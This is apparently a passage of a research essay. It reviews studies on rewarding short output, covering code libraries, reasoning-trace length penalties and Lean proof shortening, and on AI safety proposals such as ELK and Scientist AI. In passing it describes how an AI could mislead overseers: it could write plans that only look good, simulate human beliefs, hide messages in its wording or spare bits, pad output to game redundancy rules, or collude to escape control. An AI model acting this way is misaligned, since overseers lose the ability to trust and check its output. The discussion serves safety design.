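The researchers gave the library of functions to Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, and measured how many new tasks it solved. These are averages over three runs:

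| Tasks | No library | Unnamed functions | Functions with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Codex did worse with the unnamed functions on all three kinds of task. On strings, its average fell by 22.9 points. (The text of the paper gives 30.6, which is the difference between the best runs.) Grand and colleagues suggest that rewriting the examples with unnamed functions had obfuscated them. They therefore had newer language models name and describe each function based on how it was used, so that `fn_42` became `vowel_regex`. This regained 9.7 points on strings, 2.3 on scenes and none on drawing, where some of the descriptions were vague or wrong. For instance, the names of two functions that drew polygons mentioned moving and rotating but not polygons. The runs varied so much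 that only the fall on strings is clearly larger than the noise.

The unnamed functions were much more useful to a search program that tries combinations of functions and ignores their names. Adding the library of unnamed functions to the basic commands raised the share of tasks this program solved from 22.0 to 50.7 per cent for strings, from 29.1 to 93.9 per cent for scenes, and from 0.9 to 30.6 per cent for drawings. So the compressor had found useful structure, but Codex had trouble using it without names. Human programmers are probably more like Codex, because they find mistakes faster when names are full words. Codex was far weaker than the models of 2026, though, and a current model might work out what `fn_42` does from its definition.

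### Scoring code by how predictable it is

The best evidence that description length can stand in for what people want comes from Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. Their system, LIBRARIAN, also moves shared code from several programs into a library. They considered minimizing the number of tokens, but pointed out that the shortest program may not be natural or elegant, and gave code golf in the language Perl as a warning. LIBRARIAN instead scores a rewrite by its improbability under a language model, which serves as the reference distribution:

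score = −log p(library) − the sum of log p(program | library) over all programs

The lowest score wins, as long as the programs still pass at least as many tests as before. A call to a well-named function adds little to the score, because the library is already in the language model's context and the model can predict the call. A golfed program gets a high score for its length, because much of it is hard for the model to predict.

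On collections of 30 competition programs, LIBRARIAN reduced the token count by 34 per cent and the description length by 47 per cent. The code needed about a fifth fewer bits per token, so it was more predictable as well as shorter. Selecting for low description length also reduced the token count and a standard measure of how much a program branches, but selecting for either of the other two did not reduce all three. Without this kind of selection, rewriting can make code much longer. When coding agents combined small software projects, the description length rose to between 1.9 and 9.1 times the original in the reported examples.

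To compare the score with human judgement, Kovačič and colleagues prepared 19 pairs of rewrites, each consisting of three programs and a library. Four judges chose the better rewrite in each pair without knowing the scores. Their choices agreed best with description length, with token count a reasonable second.

This is encouraging for using length as a proxy, but the test was small and narrow. The paper's authors served as the judges. With 19 pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, so a modest gap between two measures could easily be due to chance. The judges' instructions were to care most about whether the library's functions would be useful in other programs, and to ignore comments and minor differences in naming, so the study could hardly have detected the loss of comments or clear names.

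The pressure was also weak, because LIBRARIAN chose the best of eight candidates, all written by a language model instructed to produce a sensible library. Choosing one of eight is only three bits of selection. Training a model on the same score for thousands of steps would apply much more pressure, and might lead to programs unlike any that the judges saw.

Text can also become shorter by becoming less predictable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told language models to compress documents without regard for human readers, using symbols, emojis and words from any language. The compressed text could keep nearly all of its meaning for other models at as little as 27.9 per cent of the original length. The researchers then asked university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro multiple-choice questions about ten long texts. The students were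 less accurate with the compressed versions than with the originals, while Gemini remained highly accurate.

This experiment is rare direct evidence that extreme compression can hurt people more than machines. But the models had instructions to abandon readability, so it doesn't show that rewarding brevity alone would have the same result. Machines also lost accuracy when the compression didn't suit them. A DeepSeek model answered 94.4 per cent of questions correctly from the full texts, 90.2 per cent from versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and only 69.6 per cent from versions compressed by a Kimi model.

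These compressed texts save much less when length is measured in bits under a language model than when it is measured in tokens. Under one of the models that Zhu and colleagues used, the original texts took about 2.9 bits per token, ordinary summaries 3.0 and the compressed versions 6.8. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens shrinks to 279. The token count falls by 72 per cent, but the description length falls by only 36 per cent, from about 2,900 bits to 1,900. A reward based on description length would therefore give the unreadable version about half as much credit as a reward based on token count.

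### Reasoning that other models can use

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a question. Their developers usually reward them for getting the answer right, not for making the trace easy to follow.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether weaker models can use such traces. It uses 84,396 traces from 12 models working on maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. A weaker model received the beginning of a trace and finished the problem from there, then did the same with longer and longer portions. The main measure of a trace's usefulness is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these portions.

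More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. Longer traces tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. The individual models show how loose these tendencies are:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
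| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Two of the more concise models ranked last and second to last for usefulness, but the most concise model ranked in the middle. Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote the most useful traces even though it was one of the most accurate models. Part of the advantage of long traces is built into the test, because the first tenth of a long trace contains more text than the first tenth of a short one. But a ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, so the content of the traces also mattered.

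Useful traces also made mistakes easier to catch, at least in mathematics. Weak models judged whether a trace had reached the right answer, and their warnings were more reliable when the trace came from a model that ranked high for usefulness. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the weak models didn't know enough science to check the facts, even when the trace was clearly written.

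All the readers in these tests were machines, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might need something different. OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens per problem, against 686 for Gemma-3-12B. A person would need more than 15 minutes to read the longer text and might give up or lose track, which isn't a problem for a small language model. The 12 models also differ in much more than output length, so the correlations don't show what would happen if a developer trained one of them to be brief.

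How short a text can usefully be also depends on the reader's ability. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was the shortest of four leading models' and the hardest for a standard compressor to shrink. It tended to leave out elementary steps and familiar facts. Strong models could supply what was missing and use the text with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained.

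### Penalties on the length of reasoning

Long traces take a lot of computation to produce, so developers have tried to shorten them with reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The outcome depends heavily on how developers write the reward.

One experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) penalised length in a small model with about a billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.005 for every token, so a correct answer of 200 tokens earned nothing. On a set of school maths problems, the average length fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average reward would still have risen, from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147).

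A milder penalty appears in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which describes training a model with four billion parameters on the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − 0.4 × s),

where s lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for answers that are long compared with other correct answers to the same problem. A long correct answer still earns at least 0.6, and a wrong one earns nothing however short it is. The answers became shorter, and the model stayed about as good at competition maths. It also wrote "wait" less often per token, which suggests that it changed its mind less.

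The training affected other tasks, though. Given a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word, the original model checked every word and counted the errors correctly 94 per cent of the time. After training, it was right 84 per cent of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of single words and found no mistakes. Each figure comes from about 100 attempts, so the drop is probably real. When told to work step by step, the model went back to checking every word. In ordinary conversations, the researchers saw no increase in answers that gave too little information. This is one of the few results about text that a model writes for its users.

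Some methods shorten traces without losing accuracy by delaying the length penalty. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) applies it only once accuracy is steadily improving, and then only to correct answers that are much longer than the shortest correct one. Reasoning became 40 per cent shorter on logic problems, while performance rose by 14 points, and 33 per cent shorter on maths problems, with no loss in performance.

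*ExpThink* (2026) examined what text disappears when a model is rewarded for short output. Its method cut the use of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" by 78.8 per cent and the number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, while accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 per cent. Much of the deleted text was therefore hesitation and abandoned attempts, which a reader of the finished argument wouldn't need. Easy problems lost more text than hard ones.

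The amount of output a length penalty removes is a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. *ExpThink*'s model started with over 200 steps per problem, lost 63 per cent of them and became slightly more accurate. The billion-parameter model started with fewer than 80 tokens per problem and lost 62 per cent of them, along with a third of its accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports this by comparing traces that followed the same plan at different lengths. The extra length made almost no difference to accuracy for models trained to reason. In traces from a DeepSeek model, however, steps that checked the answer were more common in the successful attempts.

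If the pressure to shorten output keeps increasing, accuracy eventually falls. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy is highest at an intermediate length in mathematics and programming. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a sharp collapse in accuracy once answers become shorter than the model needs.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to push a model with seven billion parameters into inventing a shorthand that works but that nobody else can read, by training it to meet a token budget. With moderate budgets, its reasoning became shorter and stayed readable. When the researchers gradually lowered the budget, the average length fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

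With a budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped reasoning. In one problem, runner A finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds, seven seconds ahead of B, and the model had to find A's lead in metres, which is 56. It wrote in plain English that the speeds and times were known, then stated three times that the answer was 14, without showing a calculation. It repeated the answer because the reward penalized answers for being under the budget as well as over it. The researchers found no good example of compressed reasoning that worked but that people couldn't read, though they suggest that larger models or better rewards might produce it.

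### Shorter formal proofs

Proofs can be put under stronger pressure to be short than reasoning traces can, because a checker rejects any version that has lost something essential. Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than the ones in mathlib. Later provers, which were rewarded only for validity, often wrote extremely long proofs. One such proof, for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

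The model in *ProofOptimizer* earned a reward equal to the fraction of a proof that it removed, as long as Lean accepted the result. The measure of length ignored comments and line breaks, and a long name counted the same as a short one. The reward therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged explanatory comments and longer names.

Some of the shortened proofs are clearly better. One problem from the Putnam competition defines a sequence by its first three values and a rule that gives each later value from the previous three. The task is to show that the nth value is n! + 2ⁿ. The original proof stated this formula three times, each statement nested inside the last, before the argument began. The shortened proof has 34 tokens instead of 320. It checks the first three values and then applies the rule, as a textbook proof would.

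In other cases, the model removed steps that a person would want. One problem gives three equations:

- 3a + b + c = −3
- a + 3b + c = 9
- a + b + 3c = 19

The task is to prove that abc = −56. The original proof, at 214 tokens, subtracted equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, found that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplied the three numbers. It also contained a good deal of repetition. The shortened version has 11 tokens:

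```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The commands `linarith` and `nlinarith` make Lean search for an argument by itself. The proof omits the values of b and c and the method for finding a. These details are redundant, since a reader can work them out with pencil and paper in a minute or two. In a longer proof, filling in similar omissions could take a reader hours.

Lean could usually check shorter proofs faster, but some became much slower to check because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command to try every case. When the researchers chose between versions by checking effort instead of length, they avoided these slow proofs. Of 194 competition proofs, 138 became more than 10 per cent faster to check, compared with 114 when the researchers selected for length. The proofs were slightly longer, and a time-bounded measure allows this kind of trade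 between length and running time.

*ProofOptimizer* gives the difficulty of reading long proofs as a reason for shortening them, but it didn't test the shortened proofs on human readers. *Lean Refactor* (2026) shortened proofs further, and in 42 to 67 per cent of cases the new proof depended on fewer results from elsewhere. This suggests that in those cases the system had simplified the argument instead of relying more on library results.

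Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, argue that rewarding length can favour golfing over useful lemmas. Their system picks out parts of a proof that might be useful elsewhere, designs general lemmas from them, proves the lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them. An AI judge compared the results with those of Claude Code, a coding agent, which had instructions for the same kind of reorganization:

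| Proofs | System | Words removed | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 | Claude Code | 8.3% | 3.99 |
| Putnam 2025 | Proof-Refactor | 4.5% | 4.26 |
| PutnamBench | Claude Code | 4.0% | 3.67 |
| PutnamBench | Proof-Refactor | 6.5% | 4.18 |

The longer version was more readable in the first set and the shorter one in the second, so length didn't predict which system would do better. These scores are only a rough guide to what people would prefer, partly because the judge was instructed to reward meaningful lemmas, which the system was designed to produce. People also reviewed 28 problems and agreed with the AI judge about the better version 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

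Readability is still not a standard target for this kind of work. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (November 2026) describes 60 tasks in which systems try to shorten existing Lean proofs, reduce the computation needed to check them, and keep them working across versions of Lean.

### What a reward protects

Mild pressure to shorten output seems to remove clutter, such as the abandoned attempts in the reasoning traces and the repetition of a formula that appeared three times in the Putnam proof. Compression also exposed shared structure in the vowel function and in LIBRARIAN's libraries. Stronger pressure removed steps from the small models' reasoning, as the hypothesis predicts.

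The hypothesis fits names and reminders less well, because what disappears depends on what the reward measures. LILO's compressor produced functions without names no matter how lightly it compressed. ProofOptimizer cut some proofs by more than 90 per cent under a measure that did not penalize comments or long names. A reward based on character count would put both at risk from the start, because they are easy to cut.

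The strength of the pressure to be short also depends on more than the size of the penalty. In most of these systems, an answer had to be correct or a proof valid to earn the full reward. That requirement protects the steps a model needs to write out to get the answer right, and more capable models need to write out fewer of them. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that reasoning could shrink by as much as 90 per cent with the answer still correct, and GPT-6 Astra already leaves out steps that weaker models need. Similarly, as Lean's automatic commands improve, a valid proof can omit more steps. As systems improve, a requirement to be correct will therefore protect less of what a human reader needs, even if the penalty on length stays the same.

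None of these studies trained one system under several strengths of penalty and tested how well people understood the results. The evidence from human readers consists of the authors' choices between 19 pairs of programs, reviews of 28 proofs, and students' answers about ten texts that a model had compressed on purpose. This evidence doesn't show at what point shortening begins to do more harm than good. That point probably differs between beginners and experts, but none of these tests compared them.

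## Using description length as a reward in AI built without models of people

How much explanation a text needs depends on its readers. An AI system that predicts what its readers will understand could judge how much to explain, but some researchers would rather not build such a system, because the same ability would help it mislead people.

### Why some designers would leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. When its developers test it on invented cities, it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments. If the system has learned only about transport, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may produce a plan that merely looks good, since that can be easier than producing a good one. The developers' inspection is then no longer an independent check.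 Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

Leaving out models of people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who reject strange-looking plans and adjust the system will, over many rounds, tend to keep versions whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when someone inspects a plan, whereas a system with a model of people can apply it to every plan it considers.

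The same concern applies to explanations. A system that can predict which sentence will make a reader feel that a proof makes sense could also produce that feeling for a faulty proof.

Programming errors are another reason for caution. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal. Such an error would make a system penalized for length write very long proofs, while a system rewarded for how well readers understand would write the most confusing text it could.

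*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a related reason to confine a system to one subject. A narrow AI with no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking should be unable to escape human control on its own, even if it surpasses people in its field. But several such systems with complementary skills might still collude.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive. A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use, because someone has to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't depend on people. It may also be impossible to keep out all information about people, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever created it.

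### What short descriptions are for in existing proposals

Several proposals for safer AI already reward short descriptions, but mostly for reasons other than readability.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show. Its predictions may take into account that a thief has tampered with the camera, which the people watching can't see. The developers therefore add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the information behind the AI's predictions into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it will answer that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering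 would fool a person.

One way to favour the translator is to penalize complicated reporters. A simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator must contain only a rule for each human concept. But those rules grow longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor works with atoms, the rule for counting the people in a room might be longer than a model of a person. The penalty would then produce the model of people it was meant to prevent. Christiano and colleagues find a similar weakness in penalties on computing time, though they consider those more promising.

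Both penalties apply to the reporter's program, not to the text of its answers, and are meant to make the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 entries in a contest to solve this problem, describes a proposal with the same purpose. It would compress the predictor's internal state, not the answers, as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer questions. The counterexample again involves a human simulator, because the most compact code might keep only what a person would believe.

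The contest also produced proposals to find a human simulator by testing whether its inner workings help to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that a system could contain the simulator in a scrambled form that no such test would detect. Designers who want to keep models of people out of a system would therefore do better to control its training data than to look for them afterwards. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated worlds would carry less risk than training on human text and video.

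Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses brevity mainly to find true theories. It is meant to predict and explain without goals of its own. Before the system looks at any data, each extra bit in a theory halves the theory's probability. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one is 1,024 times less probable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that this also makes the system safer, because a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits to state that agenda.

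The same paper does connect brevity with readability, saying that a preference for compact theories should encourage "representations that align with human-style explanations", and it cites the concise theories of science as an example. But scientists choose theories partly because they can understand them, so the example doesn't show that compact theories are readable in general. The paper also acknowledges that the system's more precise answers to particular questions will usually come from a neural network that people can't interpret.

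Later accounts rely more on language. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that has to state its causal explanations in words. The use of those words in many different contexts anchors their meanings. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that factual explanations will prevail because they compress many observations into a few causes. The system can show users the statements behind an answer, like a sketch of a proof.

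Scientist AI learns from human text, so it isn't an example of AI built without models of people. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, says that the system learns by trying to explain this text instead of imitating it. To explain why someone made a claim, it has to know something about that person. The case for its safety is that it has no goals, which doesn't require it to be ignorant of people.

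*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to leaving people out. The system receives pairs of observations, such as pictures before and after a change, with no text. It has to invent a set of basic operations and explain each change as a sequence of them. To favour short sequences, the training multiplies the remaining error by a factor greater than 1 for each added operation. Suppose the factor is 1.1 and the errors after one, two and three operations are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.095. The adjusted errors are then 0.50, 0.11 and 0.115, so the system uses two operations.

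Rewarding short descriptions is meant to produce operations that the system can reuse, such as "left" and "paint", instead of one-off combinations. Those names are for the paper's readers, while in the system each operation is an entry in a code table with no meaning fixed in advance. The system's theories are therefore short but use a private vocabulary. To prevent shortcuts, Baek and colleagues added a separate rule that pushes every intermediate state to correspond to a valid observation. This also means that a person could work out what an operation does by comparing the pictures before and after it.

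### The case for rewarding short output

A designer therefore goes further than these proposals by rewarding a system for short text in the hope that people will find it readable. There are still good reasons to consider doing so.

A score for length doesn't depend on whether the text convinces anyone, so it preserves the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want. Shorter output also takes inspectors less time to read, as long as each line doesn't take correspondingly longer.

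A short output also leaves less room for irrelevant or harmful material. Suppose an answer needs 300 bits and the system may use 900. The other 600 bits are enough for 75 typed characters, which could hold an appeal to the reader or a coded message. The Alignment Research Center's review points out that a system can also hide information in its choice of wording, without adding any sentences. A system that had to give the shortest possible answer would have almost no choice of wording.

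In practice, an answer may not be the shortest possible, or may tie with others for shortest, and either case would leave some room for a hidden message. Dense text also makes hidden material harder to notice. An inspector may spot a sentence that doesn't belong in an ordinary report, but has little chance of finding hidden bits in a string that already looks random.

### Expanding a short theory by fixed rules

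A designer could keep most of these advantages without assuming that short text is readable. The system would be rewarded for a short theory or proof, and a separate program, written by people and never trained, would expand it into its full form. A proof checker can expand `DD211` into a five-line proof in this way.

Fixed rules can supply anything that can be calculated, including intermediate results and worked examples. For the 47-byte solution to puzzle 261, they could run the program on the puzzle's grids and print what happens to each colour, so a reader could see cyan turning red. But fixed rules can't supply a name the theory never contained, or the reason for a choice the system never recorded.

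A system can exploit a reward for short descriptions if the reward ignores the length of the expanded version. For example, it might choose a theory that takes 50 characters to state but 80,000 steps to apply. If the designer penalizes those steps too, the system again has a reason to leave out steps that readers need.

The expansion rules reflect their authors' ideas about readers, but these ideas stay outside the system. Readers could also control the expansion themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes letting users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation, much as Lamport's proofs let readers open another level. Nobody then has to predict which gaps a particular reader will want to fill. The proposed system also keeps no memory between queries, so it couldn't build a model of its users from their questions. Asking for detail works best for people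 who know what to ask, and beginners often don't.

### Requiring a minimum of redundancy

Another idea is to reward short output but require, say, half of it to be redundant. A system can satisfy this rule by finding the shortest text it can and printing every line twice. If the designer bans exact repetition, the system can print the second copy backwards or with every letter moved one place along the alphabet.

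The length reward makes such tricks likely. To make a fraction r of a text redundant, a system with a core of n incompressible symbols has to add nr/(1 − r) predictable ones. For a core of 100 symbols and a quota of 75 per cent, that is 300 symbols. Either 300 symbols of explanation or three more copies of the core would meet the quota, and copies are easier to produce. The copies would help a reader catch a misprint, as the extra letters in telegraph codes did, but wouldn't help the reader understand the text. The reward can't distinguish explanation from padding because it doesn't use a model of people.

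### Charging for the reader's computation

A charge for computation looks more promising, because much useful explanation saves the reader work. Suppose a system can give the same result in two ways. Output A is shorter, but output B includes intermediate results that make it much quicker to unpack:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 300 | 900 |
| Steps to unpack | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
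| Length + log₂ of steps (Kt) | about 320 | about 910 |
| Length + 0.001 bits per step | 1,300 | 901 |

A scores better than B on length alone and on Kt. With a fixed penalty of 0.001 bits per step, B scores better, as it would with any penalty above about 0.0006 bits per step.

A designer can set this penalty without knowing much about people. Someone reading ordinary English at 240 words a minute, with about six bits a word, takes in 24 bits a second. If the reader needs one second for each step, unpacking A would take nearly twelve days without a break, and B about 17 minutes. A would be as quick as B only for someone who could do 40,000 steps a second. B would still be the better choice even if the estimate of one step per second were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

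The same charge gives a worse result for the prime numbers below a million. Any charge above roughly 0.06 bits per step favours the printed table over the program that stops at the square root, and one second per step corresponds to a charge of 24 bits. The table is better for looking up a number, but it doesn't explain what a prime number is. The charge measures the work needed to obtain a result, which can be very different from the work needed to understand it.

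Penalizing computation doesn't protect descriptive names, however large the penalty, because removing them leaves the number of steps unchanged. If 160 of B's 900 bits spell out such names, a version without them takes 740 bits and the same 1,000 steps. With the penalty of 1 for those steps, the total falls from 901 to 741, so the system would delete the names. It could also reduce the penalty by moving work into operations that the designer counts as one step, such as Lean's automatic commands.

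Even so, limits on computation may push a system toward theories that people can use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the equations of quantum physics take few bits to state but too much computation to apply to large molecules. A system with limited computing power would therefore rely on approximate theories, such as those of chemistry and, for still larger systems, biology. People use these theories for much the same reason. But the system would choose theories to suit its own computing power, so a powerful enough machine might not need chemistry where a person would.

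### Using another machine as the judge

A language model trained on human text could score the output by how predictable it is, as LIBRARIAN does with code. Unlike a plain count of symbols, this score would favor familiar names and phrases. But it would penalize surprising content the most. If a theorem holds for every whole number except 7, the exception may be both the most important and the least predictable part of the sentence. A system would improve its score by omitting the exception whenever it could do so without failing a test.

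The judge in this arrangement is partly a model of people. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, a predictor trained on human text learns how people use language to pursue their goals, as well as facts about the world. A designer can keep the judge separate and give the system only a score for each output. A million eight-bit scores can carry at most a megabyte about the judge, about as much as a book of 170,000 words. The system would probably learn far less than that about people, but training on the scores would still pull its output toward whatever the judge had learned from people. A judge trained only on mathematical papers should reveal less about people than one trained on novels and conversations.

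Alternatively, the designer could give the output to a weaker AI and reward the system if the weaker AI can use it. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed something similar. They would reward a question-answering system, called a reporter, when its answers helped another AI with limited computing power. However, the reporter could develop a private code, passing information to the other AI through its choice of phrasing or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers would make this harder, but the reporter might still hide messages in its answers about details that don't affect anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

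A designer could make a private code less likely by using a fixed reader that never trains alongside the system. In mathematics, this reader could be a simple program that tries to prove each line from the lines before it. If it can't prove a line within a second, the system has left too large a gap. This test needs no data about people, but a gap that is small for a program may be large for a person, as the 11-token proof that abc = −56 shows. The program also ignores names and motivation. A weaker reader trained on human text might be more sensitive to these, but it would reintroduce a model of people.

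### Asking people

Only tests on people measure readability directly. Ratings aren't enough because they can miss differences in what people understood, as they did with Fuller and colleagues' students. A better test would have readers apply the result to a new case or find a deliberate mistake. A system could still learn to prepare readers for the test's usual kinds of questions.

Including these results in the system's reward gives it a reason to learn about its readers, even if it started out knowing nothing about them. LawZero warns that rewarding AI for answers that users approve of can lead to flattery and, in more serious cases, deception. Bengio and colleagues exclude such rewards from their predictor's training, which must not depend on what happens after people receive a prediction. Whether a reader understands an explanation is one of those consequences.

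People can instead test the program that expands the theory. Suppose the designers write eight sets of rules for it, try them on readers and keep the best. Choosing one of eight takes three bits, so the experiment puts only three bits about those readers into the program's design and none into the system that finds the theories. This is still the slower kind of pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, since the designers may choose the rules that make weak results look most convincing. Including some false results in the test and checking whether readers can spot them would reduce that risk.

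### Why one score can't suit every reader

Every reward that avoids people altogether depends only on the text, so it gives a text the same score for every reader. But in McNamara's experiment with a text on heart disease, the best version depended on what students already knew. Ranking the most cohesive version highest is therefore wrong for some purposes, and so is ranking it lowest.

In algorithmic information theory, the designer would have to replace K(x) with K(x|y), where y is what the reader already knows. Any choice of y assumes something about people. If the designer leaves y out, the measure doesn't distinguish a useful reminder from padding. If the system learns y by observing its readers, it acquires the kind of knowledge the designer wanted to keep from it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should decide early whether to model people, and then do it very well or not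 at all.

The choice may not be so stark, because not all knowledge about people is equally dangerous. A list of the theorems in a first-year course describes what some readers know, but it would help a manipulative system much less than a model of what flatters or frightens them.

### Limits that readers share, and words they can look up

People differ much more in what they know than in how much they can keep in mind at once. A designer could therefore set general limits. For example, no formula may have more than 40 symbols, no step may rely on more than three earlier results, and a term must come with a reminder if it hasn't appeared for a page. If each limit is chosen from 16 possible values, the three together contain only 12 bits of information about people. The symbol limit would rule out the 60-symbol lemma in Wolfram's proof.

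A system could get around the limit on symbols by giving half of a long formula a new one-letter name. The formula would then meet the limit, but the reader would have to remember another abbreviation. General limits also suit some readers better than others, since an expert may recognise a long formula as a single familiar object.

The designer could prevent some of this by requiring the system to write in terms from a fixed, published source, such as a textbook's glossary or the definitions in Lean's main library. In K(x|y), y would then be a document that anyone can consult instead of an estimate of what is in somebody's mind. This requirement would rule out the private symbols in Baek and colleagues' system. It would also settle the language in which the designer measures length, a choice that matters a good deal for short texts.

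A discovery may need new concepts. Christiano and colleagues think that advanced AI may reason partly in terms that have no short translation into ours. If the designer bans new terms, the system may have to repeat a long phrase hundreds of times, but if they are allowed, it can rebuild its private vocabulary one definition at a time. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a new term only if the system defines it in existing terms and uses it in several different results. A checker can enforce the definition in a formal language, but no check that simple can stop a system from using a familiar English word in an unfamiliar sense.

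Even a text that follows all these rules can be hard to understand. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture uses only school algebra, and its three formulas are short enough to meet most limits on the number of symbols, but readers still needed Tao's explanation. A limit on length or a list of permitted words can exclude some unreadable answers, but a system would not have learned from either what that explanation should contain.
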